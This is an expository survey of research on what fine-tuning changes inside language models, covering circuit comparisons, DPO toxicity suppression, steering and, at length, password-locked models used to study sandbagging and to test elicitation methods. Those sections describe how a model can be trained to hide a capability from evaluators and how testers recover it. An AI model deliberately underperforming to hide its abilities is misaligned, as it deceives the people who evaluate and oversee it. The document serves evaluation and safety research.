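The size of an adapter shows how little information fine-tuning can need, but not what that information does in the network. A few hundred bytes could activate a skill the model already had, or they could connect two partial skills that had never worked together. Researchers have therefore compared models' internals before and after fine-tuning. They mostly find that a fine-tuned model still uses the original model's mechanisms, often with very small changes. But many of them chose tasks the original model could already partly do, which limits what their results can show about new capabilities.

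The models in these studies are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and simple units called neurons, which work on one token at a time. Fine-tuning normally changes the weights of these parts without adding new parts. When a study reports that a new head has "emerged", it means that an existing head that mattered little for the task now matters more.

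### Counting b by counting a

Jain and colleagues built their own models so that they would know exactly what the models could do before fine-tuning, which nobody knows for a model trained on the web. They made some with Tracr, a library that compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer. The program counted how often the letter a occurs in a string. They trained other small models on strings from artificial grammars, which are sets of string-building rules that each have a probability. Each string came with tokens naming a task and a letter, such as "count" and "a", and the models learned five families of counting and indexing tasks.

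They then fine-tuned the models to count b. In some or all of the training strings for the grammar models, b occurred exactly once more than a, so a model could either learn to count b or keep counting a and add one. Both methods give five on a string with four a's and five b's, but on a string with four a's and nine b's, counting a and adding one still gives five instead of nine.

What the models learned depended on their pretraining. Models pretrained with b as the letter to count in 30% of the counting examples learned to count b properly as long as some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. When b had been the letter in only 0.1% of the examples, the models mostly took the shortcut. They learned to count b only when some strings broke the pattern and the learning rate was the higher of the two tested.

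A model that had taken the shortcut often failed when asked to count a, but three tests suggested that it still had the ability. The first was pruning, or deleting parts of a network to see what it does without them. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons let the model count a again, and its accuracy at the new task fell accordingly. Jain and colleagues take these neurons to be the wrapper, the small transformation that turns the old count into the new answer.

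The second test was probing, which means training a linear readout on a network's activations. The readout could usually recover the number of a's from the middle of the fine-tuned model about as well as from the original. In the compiled models, the shortcut was also visible in the attention heads, which kept attending to the a's after fine-tuning at the lower learning rate.

In the third test, they retrained the models on the original task. Where b had been common in pretraining, models fine-tuned for 10,000 steps to count b recovered the ability to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps. A control model that had learned to count b but had never counted a needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate to learn to count a.

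These are good reasons to believe that an ability can survive fine-tuning that appears to remove it. But the experiments mostly use models that already have a relevant ability before fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a model pretrained on web-scale data will probably have some relevant capability. Even the capability they call "weakly relevant" is enough to solve the fine-tuning examples by the shortcut.

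The evidence was also weaker in that condition. Where b had been rare, the models needed about 3,000 steps to recover the old count, only a third fewer than the control. At the higher learning rate, the probes also recovered the old count less well, apparently because fine-tuning had damaged it. Where b had been common, the models were still not good at counting it at first, so Jain and colleagues conclude that the models learned to do so during fine-tuning. The study therefore also contains a case of fine-tuning improving an ability, although people often cite it for the view that fine-tuning only wraps old ones.

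They repeated the revival test on small language models that write children's stories. These models had learned to include features such as plot twists on request, and were then trained to leave twists out. In the cleanest comparison, this training reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. After 300 steps of training to write twists again, the share was 69% or 81%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 44% for the control. This faster relearning is evidence that some of the original ability survived, but the control also reached 81% after 3,000 steps, so a model could learn to write twists from fine-tuning alone.

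### Keeping track of boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied the base model Llama-7B rather than a toy model. The model was given lists of objects in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and asked to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. Two derivatives trained on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were right 82% of the time, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to tracking which object is in which box.

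To explain the improvement, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of components that can do the task without the rest. They used a form of activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on a different input and measures how the output changes. The circuit they found has 72 attention heads, which matched the full model's 66% when all the other heads were fixed at their average output. Some of the 72 detect where in the list the right box appears, others pass this position on, and a last group looks up the object at that position.

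The same 72 attention heads performed the same functions in the fine-tuned models. On their own, they reached 73% accuracy in Goat and 72% in FLoat, which is 89% and 88% of the full models' accuracy. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero.

The old circuit is less complete than those percentages suggest, because the base model was already at 66%. That circuit accounts for only six or seven of the 16 points that the derivatives gained, and the rest depends on heads outside it. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two derivatives from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original 72. The additional heads had the same kinds of functions as the old ones, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the existing method by using more heads for it.

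They then located the gain with a new technique, cross-model activation patching, which runs the base model and a derivative on the same prompt and copies the activity of selected heads from the derivative into the base model. Copying the heads that look up the object raised Llama-7B to the derivatives' full accuracy, but those heads feed the answer almost directly into the output, so copying their activity comes close to copying the answer. Copying the heads that pass on the position gave a smaller but still substantial gain. This is better evidence for a shared mechanism, because the base model used the copied position to find the object itself.

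The result comes from one task, and the base model was already far better than chance at it. Prakash and colleagues say one would need to test more tasks and models to know whether the result is typical.

### Toxicity that remains in the weights

Preference training can also suppress a behaviour while leaving the components behind it almost untouched. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI base model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

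Before training, the researchers found neurons that make the model more likely to produce insults and obscenities. After training, these neurons had practically the same weights as before. Every set of weights in the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means the same direction. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of just seven of these neurons by ten, the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

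Andrew Lee, the lead author, later co-wrote *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which corrects part of this account. The team set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons in each of four base models to its level after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small changes across many neurons, including some that push the output away from toxic words. When the team did the same for all the neurons whose changes reduced toxicity, the toxicity score fell below the DPO score in two models and came close to it in the other two.

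So DPO doesn't work mainly by quieting a few toxic neurons, even in GPT-2. The experiment with seven neurons doesn't prove otherwise, because amplifying them that strongly could raise toxicity whatever DPO had changed. The claim that the toxic components are still there is better supported, as Yang and colleagues also found that the neurons' output weights barely changed. Password-locked models likewise depend on a model being able to stop showing an ability without losing it. But suppressing an existing behaviour is probably easier than teaching a new one, and neither toxicity study tested teaching.

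### When the base model does badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier circuit studies used tasks the model already did well, so they chose arithmetic tasks it did poorly. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B, a small base model, from 18.3% to 79.2% on sums and differences of numbers up to 300, and from 15.7% to 91.5% on continuing number sequences.

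Wang and colleagues looked at both the components and the connections between them, and kept the 5% of connections that mattered most for each task. During training, the set of connections changed two to three times as much as the set of components. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, while the early layers hardly changed. They conclude that fine-tuning rewires a model's existing parts into a new circuit, whereas Prakash and colleagues had found an old circuit with some additions.

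The comparison of rates is weak support for this. A component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does, so connections should change more than components under almost any training. Their second experiment is more convincing. They gave larger adapters either to the five layers where the most connections had changed or to five random layers. On sums and differences, the first method scored 82.7% and the second 77.5%, averaged over five runs. On sequences, the scores were 92.2% and 81.7%. The connections that changed therefore do seem to mark where the model needs to learn.

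It is less clear whether the model learned something new, because Wang and colleagues, like Raghavendra and colleagues, scored only one answer per question. The new connections could reflect either a new capability or more reliable use of an old one.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, asked the same question about training for long chains of reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model for mathematics, with SFT on worked solutions and separately with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and mapped its circuits every 100 steps. SFT added many attention heads to the circuits. About half had appeared by step 100, and most stayed until the end. GRPO added fewer, and these appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. This fits the idea that imitating worked solutions changes a model more than practising on its own attempts does.

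The researchers switched off some of the new heads to test whether those heads affected performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1, this lowered the score on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. On the 2025 AIME, the model solved three fewer problems. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching off the new heads raised the 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

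The effects were larger in the models that Park and colleagues had trained with SFT themselves, where switching off about ten of the new heads often brought scores close to zero. But switching off heads that help answer trivia questions also brought the small DeepSeek model's score to zero on all four benchmarks. Damage to something general, such as the ability to write coherent text, could explain both results.

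Another problem is that they identified new heads by mapping the base model's circuit on the openings of its own answers, and the reasoning model's circuit on openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the heads that seem to have emerged may just respond to that style of writing, and might have been active in the base model too if it had received the same text.

### Reinforcement learning through a fixed dictionary

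Heads and neurons usually take part in many unrelated computations, so it is hard to tell what the model learned from a list of those that changed. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features, many of which people can interpret. One feature might respond to paragraph breaks and another to people's names. But training a separate autoencoder on each version of a model produces a different dictionary each time, and feature 500 in one may not correspond to feature 500 in the next.

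Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this by training a single autoencoder on activations from all versions together, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They applied it to 13 checkpoints from a 600-step GRPO run on mathematics that started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model.

The features changed gradually, and only about ten changed much. The largest change was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, close to the output. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, the delimiters around formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that weakened responded to things like the people, objects and units in a problem.

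This suggested that the model had mainly learned to format its answers differently. To check, Du and colleagues graded each answer in two ways. Strict accuracy, which the training rewarded, counted a right answer only if it was inside the required markers, while lenient accuracy counted it anywhere. They then steered the original model by adding a fixed direction to its activations while it wrote. This direction was the sum of the features that training had strengthened.

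| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the required markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Original model, steered | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering did as well as training. The confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems, so strict accuracy corresponds to 6, 23 and 21 correct answers, and the difference between steering and training is noise. The changes in lenient accuracy are also too small to mean much. Most of the improvement in strict accuracy came from putting answers where the grader looked for them.

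Longer training had a larger effect. The short run had levelled off only because its schedule had reduced the learning rate almost to zero. When the researchers continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the original model in that evaluation. Strict accuracy was also 0.408, so the model no longer lost credit for correct answers because of formatting. If the test again had 120 problems, the model solved about 13 more than the original. Better formatting can't explain that gain, but it is small enough that repeating the result on a larger test would be useful.

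A gain in correct answers can come from reweighting alone. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues collected 29 grade-school problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose its most likely next token, and got right afterwards. When they sampled the earlier model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, so all were in its accessible support at a budget of 64. But it solved them in 23.5% of single samples on average, so they were not very hard for it. A test on such problems was unlikely to reveal a new capability, and comparisons with many samples on harder problems are more informative.

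They also found a small set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing these features lowered its lenient accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. Yet adding a constant amount of each arithmetic feature to the original model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from training. In the trained model, these features stay active throughout a solution, whereas in the original model they fade as it writes. Adding a constant amount evidently doesn't reproduce whatever keeps them active at the right moments.

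The finding that little changed inside the model also needs some qualification. The autoencoder leaves about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and Du and colleagues measured the drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They could easily have missed a change in how the model carries out a later step of a solution. They also describe a synthetic benchmark for testing whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but report no results from it.

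### Steering base models towards reasoning

If reinforcement learning mostly changes when a model uses its abilities, the base model should get similar results if someone else decides when to use them. The evidence on this differs sharply between models trained by reinforcement learning and models trained by distillation.

Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they stop, write something like "Wait", and try another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They ran the base model over the distilled model's written reasoning and recorded the base model's activations about ten tokens before each backtrack. Subtracting the average activation gave them a direction associated with those moments in the base model. It was similar to the direction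 they got from the distilled model (cosine similarity 0.74).

When Ward and colleagues added the base model's direction to the distilled model, it backtracked much more often. Adding either model's direction to the base model had no effect. The base model already represented something relevant, perhaps a kind of doubt about the last step, but did not use it to backtrack until distillation connected the two. They studied only one pair of models, and the direction explains only part of the behaviour, because it is often present when the model doesn't backtrack.

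In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models reason through steering alone. They used nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a reasoning model trained from it.

1. They train a very small sparse autoencoder on sentences from the reasoning model's solutions. It sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, according to the kind of reasoning step each one performs.
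2. For each category, they train a steering vector for the base model. The vector's job is to make the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would write next, at places where the two disagree.
3. They run both models together on a new problem. Where they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a category, and the base model writes the next token while steered by that category's vector.

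The researchers then measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closed. It closed an average of 76% over three maths benchmarks for four reasoning models from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applies reinforcement learning directly to base models. For four models distilled from R1, it closed between 8% and 11%, depending on the benchmarks included. The difference remains when both reasoning models start from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, steering raised the base model's accuracy from 61% to 82% using the reinforcement-trained model, but only to 66% using the distilled one. On their own, the reasoning models scored 96% and 98%.

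Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones. The result from Ward and colleagues fits this conclusion well. On the Llama pair Ward and colleagues studied, Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid was no better than the base model on two benchmarks and barely better on the third. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores for distilled models could also mean their method failed to find good steering vectors.

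The 76% is an average over very different models. On MATH500, the hybrid closed 95% of the gap for the smallest reinforcement-trained model, whose training had added only nine points. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, whose training had added 24 and 35 points, it closed 50% and 60%, which leaves a good part of their improvement unexplained.

The hybrid also relies on the reasoning model, which reads along and intervenes at every disagreement, so some of its problem-solving might reach the base model through the steering. The steering can carry enough information to convey an answer, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that it can't because they steer only about 5% to 12% of the tokens with a handful of vectors. Steering 8% of the tokens in a 500-token solution means making 40 choices among 15 vectors, which can carry about 156 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only ten.

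It would still be surprising if broad categories of reasoning step encoded answers. Controls on two of the reinforcement-trained pairs also show that the steering has to be specific. The hybrid closed only 20% to 28% of the gap when the categories were chosen at random, and it did worse than the base model when random directions replaced the trained vectors. The experiment is good evidence that these base models can carry out many of the steps when the steering selects the kind of step. It doesn't show that they could have found the right sequence of steps on their own, which is also part of solving a problem.

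### What shared circuits can prove

When a fine-tuned model uses the same circuit as its base model, training has reused existing parts, but this doesn't show that the base model could do the task. Researchers usually call a circuit faithful if it reproduces what the full model does, including its mistakes. Wang and colleagues found circuits with at least 77% faithfulness for all five of their arithmetic tasks in the pretrained Pythia model, even though it got most of the answers wrong before fine-tuning. A faithful circuit in a base model is evidence that the model has some procedure for producing answers, though that procedure may often produce wrong ones.

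The amount of overlap between circuits means little without a baseline. Wang and colleagues found that 51 of the 100 strongest connections for addition and subtraction were also among the 100 strongest for multiplication and division, but this doesn't show that a model that can add can also multiply. Prakash and colleagues used random sets of heads as their baseline, which is a weak one because a random set of 72 heads can hardly do anything. A circuit for a related task that the base model fails at would be a harder test.

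Low overlap is just as ambiguous. A circuit can look different even if the model has gained no new capability. The model may now write in another style, which may explain the heads that emerged in reasoning models, or a connection just below the cutoff may have moved just above it.

Interventions on the base model are more informative when they use nothing from the fine-tuned model. If a short prompt or a fixed steering vector that doesn't contain the solution makes the base model succeed, the model already had the capability. A failure is weaker evidence that the capability is missing, because the intervention may have been too crude. Du and colleagues had such a failure with arithmetic features, which they could remove but not usefully add.

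The simplest comparison changed only the prompt. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the original model improved from 39.6% to 74.8% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 76.0% after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of that gain was therefore available without further training. On the harder competition problems in MATH-500, the examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. Comparing circuits can't establish whether the original model would have closed the remaining 16-point gap with more attempts.

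## What do password-locked models show about hidden capabilities?

With an ordinary model, neither test scores nor comparing circuits can show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. Researchers can instead plant an ability in a model, hide it, and see which methods find it. Greenblatt and colleagues describe this as a test bed for capabilities "definitely present in the model".

Fabien Roger, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposed the method in *Password-locked models*. He was concerned about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A developer might train a model to look weak to a regulator, or a future model might sandbag without its developer intending it. Roger, Greenblatt and two others then worked on the larger study that most later work builds on.

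### Planting an ability and hiding it

Greenblatt and colleagues make a locked model in three steps.

1. They take a capable model and, for some tasks, train it further until it is as good at the task as they can make it. They call the result the strong policy.
2. They train a much weaker model to imitate the strong policy. It mostly fails, but it does attempt the task. This is the weak policy.
3. They take a fresh copy of the capable model and train it on both kinds of answer. When the prompt contains the password, the model learns to give the strong policy's answer, and otherwise the weak policy's.

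The researchers used the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" as the password and put it before and after the problem. They then tried to unlock the model without the password. Their target was the locked model's score when given the password, so they could see how much of the hidden performance each method recovered. They used separate problems for locking, unlocking and scoring, so a method couldn't succeed by memorising solutions to the test problems.

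| Task | Problems | Capable model | Weak model | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

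A program can check the answers to three of these tasks. For the critiques, the researchers scored how similar in meaning each explanation was to a reference explanation. They set the passing score after labelling 50 critiques by hand, so the critique results are rougher than the others.

### What a few demonstrations recover

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. When there was only one demonstration, the model trained on it hundreds of times, and the researchers picked the number of repetitions that scored best on the test problems, which slightly inflates the results. But one worked solution can hardly teach a model to solve competition problems in general, so the recovery makes sense only if the model could already solve them.

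Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer is less informative than a long one and easier to memorise. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits. A single long solution could plausibly carry as much. The MMLU ability may therefore have been no better hidden than the others.

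The critique task was a different kind of exception, because the model stayed well below its score with the password however many reference critiques the researchers used. They had trained the strong policy for this task with repeated rounds of preference optimisation, which made it better than a model could become by imitating the reference critiques. When they used the strong policy's own critiques as demonstrations, the gap nearly closed.

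Weak demonstrations also often left the locked models far below the target. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama-7B, an older and less capable model, raised them above Llama-7B's own level, but adding more demonstrations of the same quality didn't close the remaining gap. A tester who didn't know about the password would have seen the score level off and could easily have mistaken that for the model's limit.

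Unlocking also generalized well beyond the demonstrations. Training on 512 problems from one branch of mathematics completely unlocked the other branches, and training on one level of difficulty unlocked the other levels. When a model was locked on both coding and mathematics, demonstrations of one unlocked the other. On MMLU, the effect varied by subject. Most of these results held even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were less effective to begin with. The training seems to activate something like a general tendency to give the best available answer in any subject.

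In one variation, the language of the problem replaced the password. The model learned to give strong answers to maths problems in English and weak answers to problems in Spanish with plain-text formulas. Training it on a few good Spanish solutions was enough to make it solve Spanish problems too. This result is harder to interpret than the others because the locked model had never produced a correct solution in that format. There was therefore no password-unlocked score to compare against, and the training may have combined two abilities instead of revealing an existing one.

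### Rewards instead of demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues used simple forms of reinforcement learning to test the case where nobody can write a good solution but a program can identify one. In expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems, trained on 64 of its best attempts, and repeated this 50 times. They also ran repeated rounds of preference optimisation on pairs of the model's own answers.

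Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. They did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and so almost never wrote a correct solution that training could reward. When the researchers instead locked models to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning had almost no successes to reward. Fine-tuning first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often helped a lot, because the model then had some successes that reinforcement learning could reward.

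All these models had the ability, so training failed because exploration did not find it. Roger had found an even clearer case in early experiments with small Pythia models. The models had to add as many as ten single-digit numbers, and the locked models left out every number after the sixth. Reinforcement learning barely raised their accuracy in any of four runs, even though two of the models could still add far better when given the password. Roger thought more training time and expertise might have solved this task, but expected that no realistic amount of exploration would solve similar ones.

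Roger's other experiment had the opposite problem. The models had to write product reviews with high star ratings, and the locked models wrote reviews of three stars or fewer. Reinforcement learning soon led them to generic praise such as "excellent product". But it did the same for a model trained only on poor reviews, which had never been taught to write good ones when given a password. The success on the locked model therefore didn't depend on the planted ability.

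### How far the lock resembles a natural one

A lock added by fine-tuning might be just a thin wrapper over the ability, and so unusually easy to remove. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers, with 18 million parameters, on a toy task of applying a sequence of named functions to four digits. The weak policy treats 16 of the 32 functions as if they did nothing. The researchers locked some models after normal training and trained others in the locked state from the start. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but still only a small number. This suggests that a lock can be easy to remove even when it isn't added by fine-tuning, though a model this small on an artificial task is very different from a language model that happens to hide an ability.

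Almost any further training may also weaken these locks. When the researchers fine-tuned locked models on the weak policy's own answers, which should have taught them nothing useful, correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. They estimate that this effect explains only a small part of the recovery produced by training on good demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways in which a naturally hidden ability could differ from a password-locked one. A password lock can be a simple if-then rule, while an ordinary model may hide an ability for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. Their weak policies had also learned to imitate the strong ones, even if badly, so reinforcement learning had some successes to reward, which might not be true in a natural case.

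For fine-tuning in general, the most important difference between password-locked models and ordinary ones is how salient the hidden ability is. Half of the examples used for locking contain the strong policy's answers, so the locked model has been trained on thousands of them. It almost never gives such answers without the password, but a single demonstration may still bring them out far more easily than a skill the model picked up from scattered web pages and was never trained on directly. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore think their results are less informative about ordinary failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging. The results don't show that one example is enough to bring out whatever a base model latently knows.

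### Later tests of elicitation methods

Researchers have since used locked models to compare methods of bringing out hidden abilities. The best-known comparison is *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports its findings: prompting and fine-tuning could both work, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and steering a model's activations failed. *The Elicitation Game* therefore recommended fine-tuning.

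Le and colleagues dispute the verdict on steering. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they set the activations to a particular value along one direction. Let h be the activations at some layer. Let v be the direction, of length 1, that separates the model's average activations with the password from those without it, and let t* be the average position along v when the password is present. The edit is

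h′ = h − (h·v) v + t* v

The second term removes the model's current position along v, and the third adds the position it would have had with the password. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the activations about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, which erases the signal, falls short of that threshold and recovered about a third of the hidden performance on average in this model. A push that is slightly too small achieves almost nothing, which may explain why earlier steering attempts failed.

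Le and colleagues applied the edit at five layers in each of eleven locked models, which had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the scores with and without the password, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than with the password. On the multiple-choice models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, the edit recovered 94% and 99% for two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It also worked on three locked models specialised in code, but recovered 39% for a general one.

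This is useful evidence because the edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers. Fine-tuning, by contrast, might partly reteach the model the task. The direction also carried over between subjects, since Le and colleagues found it with grade-school science questions and used it to bring out hidden knowledge of hazardous biology, much as Greenblatt's unlocking had spread from coding to mathematics.

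The method is much less useful, however, to a tester who doesn't know the password. Finding v and t* takes only two to five pairs of examples, but half of those examples come from the model running with the password. When Le and colleagues used a reference that didn't depend on the password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on hazardous knowledge. They also tried a direction taken from a model that underperformed because of an instruction in its prompt, but it recovered practically nothing on a model locked by fine-tuning. The results therefore show that a small change inside the network is enough to unlock these models, but they don't show how a tester without the password would find it.

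Fine-tuning isn't always reliable either. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on the same released Mistral models.

| Accuracy without the password | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% |
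| Fine-tuning a low-rank adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Training adjustments to selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |

Fine-tuning recovered little here, and putting examples in the prompt did far better. The amount of data may explain why this seems to contradict both Le and colleagues and Greenblatt and colleagues. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main experiments. If they also used four here, the poor result is about what we should expect, because Greenblatt and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions take hundreds of demonstrations.

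Results from so few demonstrations also depend heavily on chance. Niyigaba and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to underperform on MMLU, then fine-tuned it on four correct answers. Over five runs, its accuracy averaged 64%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. With 16 answers, the average rose to 74% and the standard deviation fell to two points. A tester who ran the four-answer version only once could have got a result far from the average.

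### What success and failure can prove

Experiments with password-locked models are good evidence of how often training recovers an ability that is present but hidden. When the demonstrations are good and the ability is salient, it nearly always does. But someone who fine-tunes an ordinary model usually wants to know the reverse, whether an ability the model shows after training was there before.

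Suppose a tester trains 100 password-locked models that have a certain hidden ability and 100 models that lack it. After training, 95 of the locked models show the ability. If two of the other models also show it, then 95 of the 97 successes, or 98%, revealed an ability that was already there. If 60 of them do, the share falls to 95 of 155, or 61%. The share depends on how often training teaches the ability from nothing, which experiments on locked models can't measure because those models already have the ability.

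Greenblatt's set-up includes something close to a control. The researchers made the weak policy for mathematics by training Pythia-1B on the strong policy's solutions to about a tenth of the problems, and it remained very bad at mathematics. So a modest number of good solutions isn't enough to teach competition maths to every model. But Pythia-1B is much smaller than the locked model and worse at nearly everything. The ideal control would be a 7-billion-parameter model that is as good as the locked model at everything except mathematics, which would be hard to make.

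Training on more demonstrations further weakens the evidence that a model already had a skill. One demonstration is very unlikely to have taught a general skill, but a hundred thousand might have. In the original proposal, Roger warned that fine-tuning can be "too loose as an upper bound" on what a model can already do, since it may teach the model new skills. Roger suggested looking for kinds of training that unlock planted abilities while teaching as little as possible. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that training on one correct demonstration restored full performance in all their deliberately underperforming models, but sometimes improved normal models as well.

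A failure to find an ability is also ambiguous. In the example above, if training succeeds on 95 of the models with the ability and two of those without it, five of the 103 failures come from models that have the ability. If the method finds only half of the hidden abilities, as might happen with reinforcement learning on a hard task, 50 of the 148 failures, about a third, come from models that have it. Real examples of missed abilities include Roger's adding models and some locked models that Le and colleagues designed to be harder to unlock. None of the methods they tried on these locked models, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap, although the models still answered almost as well as before when given the password.

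### Measuring what training supplied

If locked models can't separate revealing from teaching in general, the amount of information that training has to supply might. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes a measure for this. Just before the model trains on each example, one records the cost of the correct answer in bits (−log₂ of its probability, as with the compressed training examples earlier). One adds up these costs over n examples and subtracts what n new examples would cost after training:

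EDL = (cost of the n training answers, each before the model trains on it) − n × (average cost of a new answer after training)

Suppose two models both guess at random on questions with four options, so encoding each correct answer takes 2 bits. After the first model trains on one example, encoding an answer takes only 0.1 bits. Encoding the answers to five training examples therefore takes 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4 bits. Five new answers would take 0.5 bits, so the model's excess description length is the difference, 1.9 bits. The second model reaches the same level after 1,000 examples, with the bits per answer falling steadily along the way. Encoding its training answers takes about 1,050 bits and 1,000 new answers would take 100, so its excess description length is about 950 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the second model took in about 500 times as much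 information.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models, on tasks from arithmetic to complex reasoning, and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. A few bits from a single example were sometimes enough to elicit an ability. The paper's controlled experiments link the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge, a comparison that locked models alone can't provide.

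The measure still doesn't settle every case. It depends on the training method as well as the model and the data, so a poorly chosen learning rate can change the number. Like program length, it also doesn't account for computation, although this matters much less for a few steps of supervised fine-tuning than for a long run of reinforcement learning.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The paper presents this count as a potential way to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. But nobody had deliberately hidden abilities in these models, so the evidence that the abilities were latent is the small number of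 parameters, and there is no password to check that conclusion against.

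## Can reinforcement learning solve problems the base model cannot?

Researchers know that a locked model has the ability they are testing for, but they don't know this about an ordinary base model. They can instead give the base model and its reinforcement-trained derivative many attempts at the same problems and compare which problems each solves at least once. If training only reweights existing abilities, the base model should catch up given enough attempts. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the base models caught up and then solved more problems than the trained models. This is strong evidence about the usual method of training on mathematics, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Other researchers have disputed the result, some more convincingly than others.

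### Where the curves cross

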